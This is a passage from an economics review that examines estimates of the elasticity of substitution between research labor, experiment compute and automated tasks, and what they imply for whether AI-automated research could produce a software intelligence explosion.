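Davidson and the Epoch AI writers had only a factory estimate to argue about. Later in 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the compute elasticity, σ, using what four AI companies paid for staff and computing power and how much of each they used. They got contradictory answers depending on what they assumed research needs. If it needs computing power of any kind, σ is about 2.6, and researchers can easily replace compute. If it needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ is about zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both answers come from the same data, so more accurate data alone might not reconcile them.

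### What each value implies

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once a company has AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Suppose the company employs H people and its inference chips can at first run N AI researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so research labor is

L = H + A·N

where A, the quality of algorithms, starts at 1. When A is large, the human researchers hardly matter, and research labor doubles whenever A does. Experiment compute stays fixed. The speed of progress is proportional to A^φ·F^λ, as in the first section, so the outcome depends on how research effort, F, responds when only labor grows.

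| σ | Effect on F when labor doubles, once labor is abundant | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | F doubles | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | F rises by a factor of 2^(1−γ) | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | F stays the same | φ > 1 |

If labor and experiment compute are substitutes (σ > 1), F grows in proportion to A, so λ has its full effect. At σ = 1, labor's influence depends on its weight, 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on experiment compute. If γ is two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises F by only 26 percent, however many there already are. If the two inputs are complements (σ < 1), F approaches a ceiling as A grows, so only φ matters.

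These conditions describe what happens after AI labor has become very abundant, which may take a long time if σ is close to 1. With equal weights, a 1 percent increase in labor at first raises F by 0.5 percent. This effect reaches 0.9 percent after labor has grown 36-fold if σ is 2.58, but only after it has grown about 30 billion-fold if σ is 1.1. An elasticity slightly above 1 would therefore behave much like an elasticity of exactly 1 over any practical forecast period.

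### Inferring σ from what companies buy

When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost uses more compute per researcher. How much more depends on σ. If w is the wage, r the price of compute and K the amount of experiment compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A company would then use about 5 times as much compute per researcher if its σ were 0.7, 10 times as much if it were 1, and 380 times as much if it were 2.58. Whitfill and Wu fit a line to this relationship, with a separate constant for each company to allow for lasting differences between them. The slope is their estimate of σ.

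Raval estimated the factory elasticity in a similar way, but compared plants in different places in the same year. Whitfill and Wu mostly compare the same companies in different years. As a result, anything else that made AI companies use more compute per researcher over the decade, such as the discovery that larger models work better, looks like a response to cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation in their data.

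The data end in 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those years add up to 25 observations, but Whitfill and Wu report 27 in their regressions. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages are most reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, because the companies' financial statements give total staff costs. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the cloud rental price of the chips they think each company was using. They assume that AI did no research before 2025.

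The weakest data are on experiment compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu started from estimates of the compute each company used to train its models. They then assumed that experiment compute was always one-third of that, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

### The same history with two elasticities

The first version of the estimate uses experiment compute as it is. The second counts near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest training runs. If experiment compute is K and training compute is T, the number of such experiments is

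E = x·K/T

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. A company that doubles both its experiment compute and the size of its training runs can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

The table shows the estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data used | Any compute | Near-frontier experiments |
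|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

If researchers became more skilled, their pay would rise and each could use more chips, which could be mistaken for a response to prices. To avoid this possible bias, Whitfill and Wu predicted each company's wages from local pay for skilled workers. The results, in the row with predicted wages, barely changed.

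A made-up example shows how one history can give two elasticities. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the number of researchers grows tenfold, while experiment compute and the largest training run both grow a thousandfold. Experiment compute per researcher rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in the price of compute. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2.

We can instead count near-frontier experiments. The company can run as many of these as before, so the number per researcher has fallen tenfold. Each one uses a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. A tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold price increase means σ is 0.5.

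In both calculations, spending on computing has grown 100-fold and spending on staff tenfold. When an input's share of the budget rises, that is a sign of substitutes if the input got cheaper and of complements if it got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu explain that wages took up a shrinking share of the budget in their data, so whether the inputs are substitutes or complements depends on whether what researchers need got cheaper or more expensive.

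A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu also simulated random errors in the data to reflect their uncertainty about each source, which raised the standard errors to 0.66 for the first version and 0.42 for the second. With those errors, the second version is compatible with any σ from zero to about 0.7. If experiments and labor have equal weights, unlimited research labor would then speed up progress by a factor of between 1 (no speedup) and about 5.

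### Is the second version more credible?

When they first posted their results online, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. They conceded that this logic was "far from airtight", since both versions could be wrong.

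The test is even weaker than that, because Whitfill and Wu assume that experiment compute is a third of training compute. Once they add training compute to the regression, the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. The regression then tests only whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when compute was cheap relative to wages. The estimate of −0.10 means they employed very slightly more. The overlap also helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

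Errors in the training figures make this worse. If those figures are too noisy to explain the growth in staff, the regression attributes that growth to cheaper compute, which pushes the estimate of σ down and can make it negative. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

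The first version is less sensitive to this assumption. A reader of the online post calculated that the method put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that a constant error would change only the constant in the equation, not the slope. But the estimate would be biased if the size of the error changed with prices, and Whitfill agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the result.

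Later evidence suggests that one-third is far too low if training compute means the compute used in the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put those runs at 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest, which includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, was therefore three to nine times as large. The one-third ratio comes from reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" and $1 billion on "research". Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two.

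These figures are snapshots, so they can't show how the ratio changed after 2014. The estimate of 2.58 is too high if experiment compute grew more slowly than training runs, and too low if it grew faster. The figures also measure dollars rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. Still, the ratio varies nearly threefold among three companies, so it is unlikely to be a constant.

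### Correcting for better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price of chips. After a reader raised this point, Whitfill adjusted the prices by assuming that algorithms had doubled in efficiency every eight months. The estimate of σ for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). The near-frontier estimate doesn't need this correction, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

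The last row of the table above, from the paper's appendix, has the same 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the appendix results "qualitatively similar" to the main ones, although labor and compute are complements at 0.89 and substitutes at 2.58. A 95 percent confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.69 to 1.09, which includes the factory estimate of 0.7 and Davidson's whole range of 0.83 to 1. With equal weights, the cap on research speed would be about 5 times today's speed at the bottom of the interval and about 270 times at 0.89, with no cap at the top.

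However, the correction seems to be incomplete. If an algorithm doubles the work a chip can do, it halves the price of effective compute, but it also doubles the amount of effective compute the company has. The equation Whitfill posted adjusts the price and not the quantity. Adjusting both gives

ln(A·K/H) = σ·ln(A·w/r) + constant

In the made-up example, suppose algorithms also became 100 times as efficient. The effective price of compute then fell 1,000-fold relative to wages, and effective compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold, so σ is 4/3. Adjusting the price but not the quantity would compare the 1,000-fold fall with the original 100-fold rise and give a σ of 2/3, making compute and researchers look like complements when they are substitutes.

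If prices, compute and staff all followed steady trends, the full correction moves σ toward 1 but can't move it past 1, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the equation. The reported figures of 2.58 and 0.89 then together imply a fully corrected σ of about 1.5. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the data, but it means that algorithmic progress is not a good reason to treat raw compute and labor as complements.

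### Compute's share of the budget

We can also see this from spending alone. In the formula above, the ratio of compute spending to wages is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1). If σ is 0.7 and compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to wages, that ratio should fall to a quarter of its former level. In response to Davidson's note, a critic of low elasticities argued that the ratio has instead risen at AI companies. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries.

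The same critic pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labor and compute were strong complements, most of that compute should have been nearly useless without enough researchers to use it. Davidson found this a compelling objection to a low σ for raw compute.

The objection doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments. As a company's training runs get larger, it must buy more compute to run the same number of experiments at that scale, which would raise compute's share of the budget even if σ were zero. Rising spending on compute therefore doesn't show which input matters, but it is evidence against combining raw compute with a low elasticity, as the fivefold cap in the previous section does.

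Budgets also give a reason to doubt an elasticity as high as 2.58. At that elasticity, if compute became 100 times cheaper relative to wages, spending on compute would rise more than 1,400-fold relative to spending on wages. A company that now splits its research budget equally between the two would have spent less than 0.1% of it on compute before the price fell, which seems too little for a laboratory that trained neural networks.

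All these inferences assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Another reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. If so, Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the reader thought it spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold gap. Whitfill replied that OpenAI's figures give a ratio of 0.7, which would reduce the gap to about 3.5-fold, but accepted the broader point. Hiring very quickly is expensive and chip buyers get bulk discounts, and if these effects changed over the decade, they would bias the estimate of σ.

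### If software improves both inputs

If better algorithms make experiments and AI researchers more efficient at the same rate, both inputs grow together and the condition for explosive growth does not depend on σ, as the previous section explained. In the discussion of the online post, Whitfill worked out what happens if the two inputs improve at different rates.

This model has two kinds of algorithm quality, one for experiments and one for AI labor, and each has its own φ. Research effort combines both inputs and contributes to both kinds of progress with the same λ. If σ is above 1, it is enough for φ + λ to exceed 1 for either kind of algorithm. If σ is below 1, φ + λ must exceed 1 for both, because the slower input holds back the faster one. (The exception is the unlikely case in which φ for AI labor is above 1 by itself.)

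For example, if λ is 0.6 and φ for AI labor is 0.5, their sum is 1.1. If φ for experiments is 0.45, the sum for experiments is 1.05, and growth explodes whatever σ is. If φ for experiments is 0.3, that sum is 0.9, and growth explodes only if σ is above 1. The compute elasticity therefore affects whether growth explodes only when one kind of progress could sustain an explosion and the other couldn't. Whitfill said working this out had changed their mind about how much σ matters.

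Another participant doubted that experiments would become cheaper as quickly as AI labor. Most experiments involve training models, while AI labor only involves running them, so an advance that makes one cheaper may not do the same for the other. The difference could shrink if research shifts from testing designs to generating training data, which mostly involves running models.

If research requires near-frontier experiments, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them as long as it uses the saved compute to train more capable models. The company could instead keep its models at the same capability for a while and test them with less and less compute. Whitfill raised this possibility but was unsure how to model it. The benefit depends on how much researchers can still learn from models of a fixed capability. If AI researchers also learned to extrapolate from smaller tests, as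 Davidson thinks they might, x in the formula for E would rise.

Another critic, who modeled AI research with a constant stock of compute, objects to relying on a CES function at all. A CES function describes how the labor and compute available today combine into today's research. Even if extra labor adds little today, the ideas that researchers accumulate could make the same chips and the same number of AI researchers more productive tomorrow. With compute fixed, the critic's model reduces to

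dA/dt = constant × A^s

where s combines three effects. Ideas get harder to find, which lowers s. Algorithms also get more out of each chip and make AI researchers more effective, and both of these raise it. Progress explodes if s is above 1. The critic considers the effect on AI researchers the most important unknown, because no other field has had researchers who improve with its discoveries.

The objection holds for a CES function by itself, and so for the simple cap on research speed in Davidson's note. It doesn't apply to Whitfill and Wu, who put the CES function inside an equation for how algorithms improve over time. But their main model does lack the second effect, in which algorithms get more out of the chips used for experiments. The critic's model also assumes a value for the elasticity, since multiplying powers of labor and compute together makes σ exactly 1.

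### What happens if σ is 1

Anson Ho and Whitfill explored that middle case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. At σ = 1, the condition in the table above is equivalent to

(1 − γ)·r > 1

where r is now the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), rather than the price of compute. They set compute's weight, γ, from its share of research spending. OpenAI's $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries give 59 percent, and adjustments such as counting only research staff and including their stock raise that to about 75 percent. They used two-thirds, which means that r must exceed 3. At 59 percent it would have to exceed 2.4, and at 75 percent it would have to exceed 4.

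Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. Using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, they got central estimates above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, but with wide margins of error. For language models they also used OpenAI's own inputs. Its compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while algorithms improved at 1.1. Weighting the inputs by their cost shares gives

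r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is already slightly below 1, and holding compute fixed reduces it to about 0.32.

Both measures of research effort are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique the transformer took largely from computer vision. OpenAI's inputs leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the company. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r. But if better algorithms don't also reduce the compute that experiments need, r would have to be three times as high for an explosion to be possible at σ = 1 with fixed compute.

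Ho and Whitfill concluded that we would learn more from controlled experiments than from further analysis of existing data. They proposed giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If the improvements usually do, researchers have less need for near-frontier experiments, and the first of Whitfill and Wu's two versions becomes more plausible. A full test would require a training run at the frontier, which few organizations can afford.

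### Newer work and proposed experiments

Nobody seems to have published a better estimate since. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and two co-authors assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, not labor, mainly to simplify their model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the pair's 2025 findings "inconclusive".

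That paper tries to avoid the compute elasticity by measuring the feedback loop directly. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, and calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. Even if that report is accurate, which the paper questions, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. The calculation describes the feedback at today's mix of labor and compute, but if labor grows much faster than compute, σ determines how quickly the feedback weakens.

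Adding newer years to Whitfill and Wu's data would be complicated, because AI now does some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate for 2026 would have to count these AI systems as labor, but according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, no data are available on what companies spend on them.

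The paper suggests three ways to measure σ. The most expensive is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Running the same experiment with AI labor instead of people would be cheaper. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answers would help establish the weights of labor and compute, but they would provide little evidence about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1, and 1.47 times as fast if σ is 2.58. Managers could not guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With 100 times the researchers, progress would be 2, 10 and 35 times as fast, respectively. A trial with AI labor could test increases that large, so it would be more informative than the survey and perhaps than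 a trial with people.

Such a trial would still have to separate a shortage of compute from the difficulty of dividing up the work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If the agents shared a fixed amount of experiment compute, diminishing gains from adding agents could mean either that σ is low or that the agents coordinated badly. Repeating the trial with compute that grows in proportion to the number of agents would help to tell the two apart, because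 the added compute would remove the shortage without fixing poor coordination.

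## Tadepalli on automated and human-only research tasks (2026)

Whitfill and Wu asked how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI instead studied substitution between the research tasks AI can do and the ones only people can do. Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution between them, so Tadepalli borrowed a value of 0.61 that ultimately comes from studies of capital and labor. The borrowed value matters less here than in the factory argument, because the result depends mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

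### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

In the model, a company has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of inference chips. Better technology raises *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work each unit of inference compute does on those tasks. The supply of AI labor is efficiency times the stock of chips.

Two limits apply to the total amount of research. It can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labor, L + X. It also can't exceed

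L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of researchers, X is AI labor in researcher-equivalents and α is the share of tasks AI can do. This is the ceiling that human-only tasks impose, which also appeared in the section on Davidson and colleagues.

The table shows how much research a company with 100 researchers can do when σ is 0.61. All amounts are in researcher-equivalents.

| AI labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
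|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 580 | 21,000 | 96,000 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 37,000 | 13 million |

If only efficiency improves, the company moves down a column. When AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labor from 1,000 to 100,000 increases research by only about a third, because the human-only tasks limit progress. If only capability improves, the company moves along a row. In the top row, this doesn't increase research, since the same chips must cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, without which research eventually stalls.

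Both kinds of progress must also outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A software intelligence explosion occurs if two ratios are above 1:

r_E = g_ν/g_R

r_C = g_α/((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of the research labor that produced both. The first ratio is r, the returns to research from earlier sections, applied to inference. If r_E is 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

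The second ratio, which has 1 − σ as its denominator, determines how much the ceiling rises when the human-only share falls. When σ is 0.61, each 1 percent fall in that share raises the ceiling by about 2.6 percent.

### Working out the ratios

Since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, Tadepalli can't observe g_α and replaces it with k·s·g_h, which combines the growth of AI's "time horizon" with data on how long tasks take. The calculation then has six inputs. Growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

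| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of AI output per unit of inference compute | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R | Growth of research labor | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| g_h | Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k | How quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

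The efficiency ratio is

r_E = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

The 0.86 comes from the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the inference compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other three estimates, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, concern the compute needed to train models. The lowest counts only innovations that help equally at every scale. Using the inference estimate alone would raise r_E to 1.36, while using the lowest alone would reduce it to about 0.1.

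The capability ratio is

r_C = k·s·g_h/((1 − σ)·g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

(The rounded inputs give 3.47.) At baseline, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, but efficiency is improving only slightly faster than required. Reducing efficiency growth by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion.

### Using time horizons to measure automation

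METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that people would spend on the shorter tasks.

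How quickly the human share of work shrinks as the horizon grows depends on how much work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that, beyond a certain length, the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the remaining human work. Part of the horizon's growth came from larger training runs, which a software-only explosion would not have, so the factor s keeps only the part due to better algorithms.

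The estimate of k relies on 15 tasks longer than four hours, out of 96 in METR's test suite with measured human completion times. METR assembled these tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the suite's total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 37 percent. Doubling the horizon from four to eight hours would therefore automate half of the remaining work in the suite, not 60 percent. That corresponds to a k of 1 and an r_C of about 2.6. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives a k of only 0.52.

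METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. If AI is always somewhat worse at messier research work, r_C doesn't change, because the calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate. But r_C is too high if AI improves more slowly at messy work than at METR's tasks.

In the baseline, software and larger training runs together would cut the human-only share by 92 percent a year. In METR's suite, AI would go from doing 26 percent of the work at a four-hour horizon to about 94 percent a year later. By comparison, firms in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation automate only 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year.

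Researchers could use data from inside an AI company to check whether automation is moving this fast. In a 2026 report for the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Their ratings are more direct evidence of how much research is automated than a time horizon is, though they cover only one company. Favaro and Wright published only aggregate shares, not the task list or individual ratings, so Tadepalli could not use their tasks in place of METR's.

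Aggregate shares from two dates would still be enough to estimate g_α. If the human-only share fell from 50 to 40 percent in a year, g_α would be ln(50/40), or about 0.22, and r_C would be at most 0.67, too low for an explosion. The shares would have to weight tasks by how long people would take to do them without AI. Staff spend little time on work that AI has taken over, so weighting by current staff time would understate how much AI has automated.

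Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a broader shortage of data. Most evidence comes from AI benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering and rarely cover choosing which ideas to pursue. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided among uses, and what share of research spending goes to capital. Researchers could eventually use these records, along with data on the automated share, to estimate the research-task elasticity directly. They would check whether AI's share of research costs falls when AI labor becomes cheaper but takes on no new tasks.

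### The 49 percent result

To reflect uncertainty about the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from the ranges in the table above. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of them, only the capability ratio was in 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio was in 7 percent, and neither was in the remaining 7 percent.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The figure is the share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence, and the data are too weak to support a precise probability. The data also cover different periods, with the inference estimate running from April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff figures going back to late 2022.

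A more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limiting factor. The efficiency ratio was lower than the capability ratio in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning σ would remove only 2 percent.

### Where 0.61 comes from

Tadepalli took the elasticity of 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the world economy that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI. In *GATE*, it measures substitution between labor tasks in producing goods and services. The default is ρ = −0.65, which corresponds to σ = 0.61, and users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2 (σ from 0.17 to 0.83).

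That default comes from the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Knoblach and colleagues found for capital and labor in the US economy. *GATE* converts both ends of the range to ρ and averages them. The printed calculation gives −0.65, but the correct average is −0.69, which would make σ 0.59. With that correction, r_C would still be about 3.3.

The number has therefore changed pairs twice, from capital and labor to tasks in the economy, and then to tasks in AI research. *GATE* doesn't use 0.61 for either of the other pairs. World output in the model is proportional to capital raised to the power of 0.35, so the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole is exactly 1. The pair that Knoblach and colleagues studied thus has a different value from the one they found. Research enters *GATE* as dollars of spending on hardware and software, with no elasticity between research tasks. (A figure of 0.35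 does appear among the research inputs as an "elasticity", but it describes how much research labor increases when spending does.)

Tadepalli also cites two other models that draw on capital–labor estimates. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses an elasticity of 0.5. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson uses ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) between tasks in the economy and applies the same reasoning to research tasks.

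Davidson's 2023 model distinguishes more pairs of inputs than the later models do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has separate CES functions for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Some tasks in the first two need physical equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labor with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

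We can convert these caps into elasticities with the ceiling formula. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives capital half the weight in GDP and 30 percent in hardware research. A sixfold cap then implies a σ of about 0.72, and a 100-fold cap a σ of about 0.79. (A footnote in the report gives a cap of fourfold for GDP, which would imply 0.67.)

| Pair | *GATE* | Davidson (2023) | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
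| Tasks in goods and services | 0.61 | 0.67 | not modeled |
| Capital and labor in goods and services | 1 | about 0.72 | not modeled |
| Tasks in research | not modeled | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Equipment and labor in hardware research | not modeled | about 0.79 | not modeled |

For software research, Davidson replaces equipment with compute for experiments, and notes that a limited supply could hold back progress. Tadepalli leaves this pair out, but cites Whitfill and Wu's estimates for it when choosing a range for σ. The range extends down to 0 because of their near-frontier estimate of −0.10. Their other estimate, 2.58, is far above the range's upper limit of 0.83, which comes from *GATE*. Tadepalli acknowledges that these estimates concern a different kind of compute and are only indirect evidence about research tasks. If they are used at all, it is hard to see why only the lower one should influence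 the range. An elasticity of 1 or more would automatically satisfy the capability condition.

### Does the borrowed number matter?

If capital–labor estimates are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, as Jones and Tonetti argue, 0.61 is probably too high. Replacing it with their value of 0.3 reduces r_C from 3.45 to about 1.9. Even at σ = 0, r_C is about 1.35. The capability condition still holds, and r_C is still higher than r_E.

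No correction to σ can change the baseline result, because the human-only share shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year from software progress alone, while AI labor grows at only 0.92. New tasks open up to AI faster than the supply of AI labor grows, so human bottlenecks don't become the limiting factor, however strong the complementarity.

Small changes to the other inputs make σ more important, as the next table shows. Tadepalli uses the trend since 2023, in which METR's horizon doubled every 131 days, but over 2019–2025 it doubled every 196 days. The third column gives r_C with that slower trend, and the fourth uses the lowest value of k in the range. The last column gives the approximate share of simulated draws that would explode if σ were fixed and the other inputs varied as before.

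| σ | r_C at baseline | r_C with slower horizon growth | r_C with k = 0.52 | Draws that explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 1.29 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.69 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 54% |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 1.37 | 56% |
| 0.83 | 7.92 | 5.29 | 3.14 | 56% |

σ explains only 2 percent of the variance, but it is more important than that figure suggests. Lowering σ from 0.61 to 0 reduces the share of explosive draws from 56 to 34 percent. Both findings can be right because each draw either explodes or doesn't, and knowing σ usually leaves the outcome very uncertain. Raising σ above 0.61 makes almost no difference, since efficiency progress is fast enough for an explosion in only 56 percent of draws.

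With k at 0.52, correcting σ from 0.61 to 0.3 lowers r_C from above 1 to below 1, and the explosion disappears. So the borrowed elasticity is harmless only if automation is about as fast as the time horizons suggest. Data like Favaro and Wright's would help here too, by showing whether the disagreement over σ needs to be settled.

As in the earlier models, σ would stop mattering if AI took over every task, but the human-only share in Tadepalli's model never reaches zero. If an AI is better than any person at, say, choosing research directions, the model counts this only as more of the same work per chip. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment.

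### Adding experiments to the model

Tadepalli says that the model leaves out experiment compute, "one of the biggest potential bottlenecks" to an explosion. Adding it could change the conclusion much more than any correction to the research-task elasticity.

Suppose a second CES function combines Tadepalli's research labor, human and AI, with a fixed number of useful experiments. As in the factory argument, an explosion then requires both ratios to stay above 1 after being multiplied by labor's share of research costs. With r_E at 1.07, labor's share would have to be at least 93 percent, leaving at most 7 percent for experiments. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds.

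If the compute elasticity is exactly 1, labor's share stays at one-third and both ratios would have to exceed 3 for an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulation, the lower of the two ratios exceeds 2.21 in only 2.5 percent of draws, so at most 2.5 percent would produce an explosion, instead of about half. This still overstates the chance of an explosion, because past efficiency gains came partly from growth in experiment compute. Counting that growth as a research input would raise g_R to 1.15, the top of Tadepalli's range, and reduce r_E to 0.8 before any adjustment for labor's share.

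If the compute elasticity is below 1, no draw would explode unless better algorithms also let the company run more useful experiments on the same chips. Davidson and his critics disagree about whether they do.

More of Tadepalli's result would hold if the compute elasticity were high. At 2.58, labor's share of costs rises as AI labor becomes abundant. Starting from equal shares, it reaches 93 percent once research labor has grown about 77-fold, after which the baseline ratios are high enough for progress to accelerate. Until then, growth would slow at a company whose progress depended on efficiency, so the model's long-run explosion might look like a fizzle for years.

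## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the six arguments, only Whitfill and Wu's relies on an elasticity of substitution (σ) estimated for the inputs its conclusion is about. Their data gave two contradictory estimates.

| Argument | Pair the conclusion is about | Pair measured | σ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Remote and in-person tasks | Mostly work at home and at the workplace | 0.5 to 10 | Output rises between 1.5-fold and 300-fold |
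| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks throughout the economy, including research | Capital and labor | 0.3 | Automating a third of GDP adds less than a fifth to it |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI and human labor, in production and research | None | 1 | Growth explodes once AI does 13 percent of all tasks |
| Erdil and Barnett, with Davidson's reply | Research labor and experiment compute | Capital and labor in US factories | 0.7 (Davidson: 0.83 to 1) | A software explosion is unlikely (Davidson: 10 to 40 percent) |
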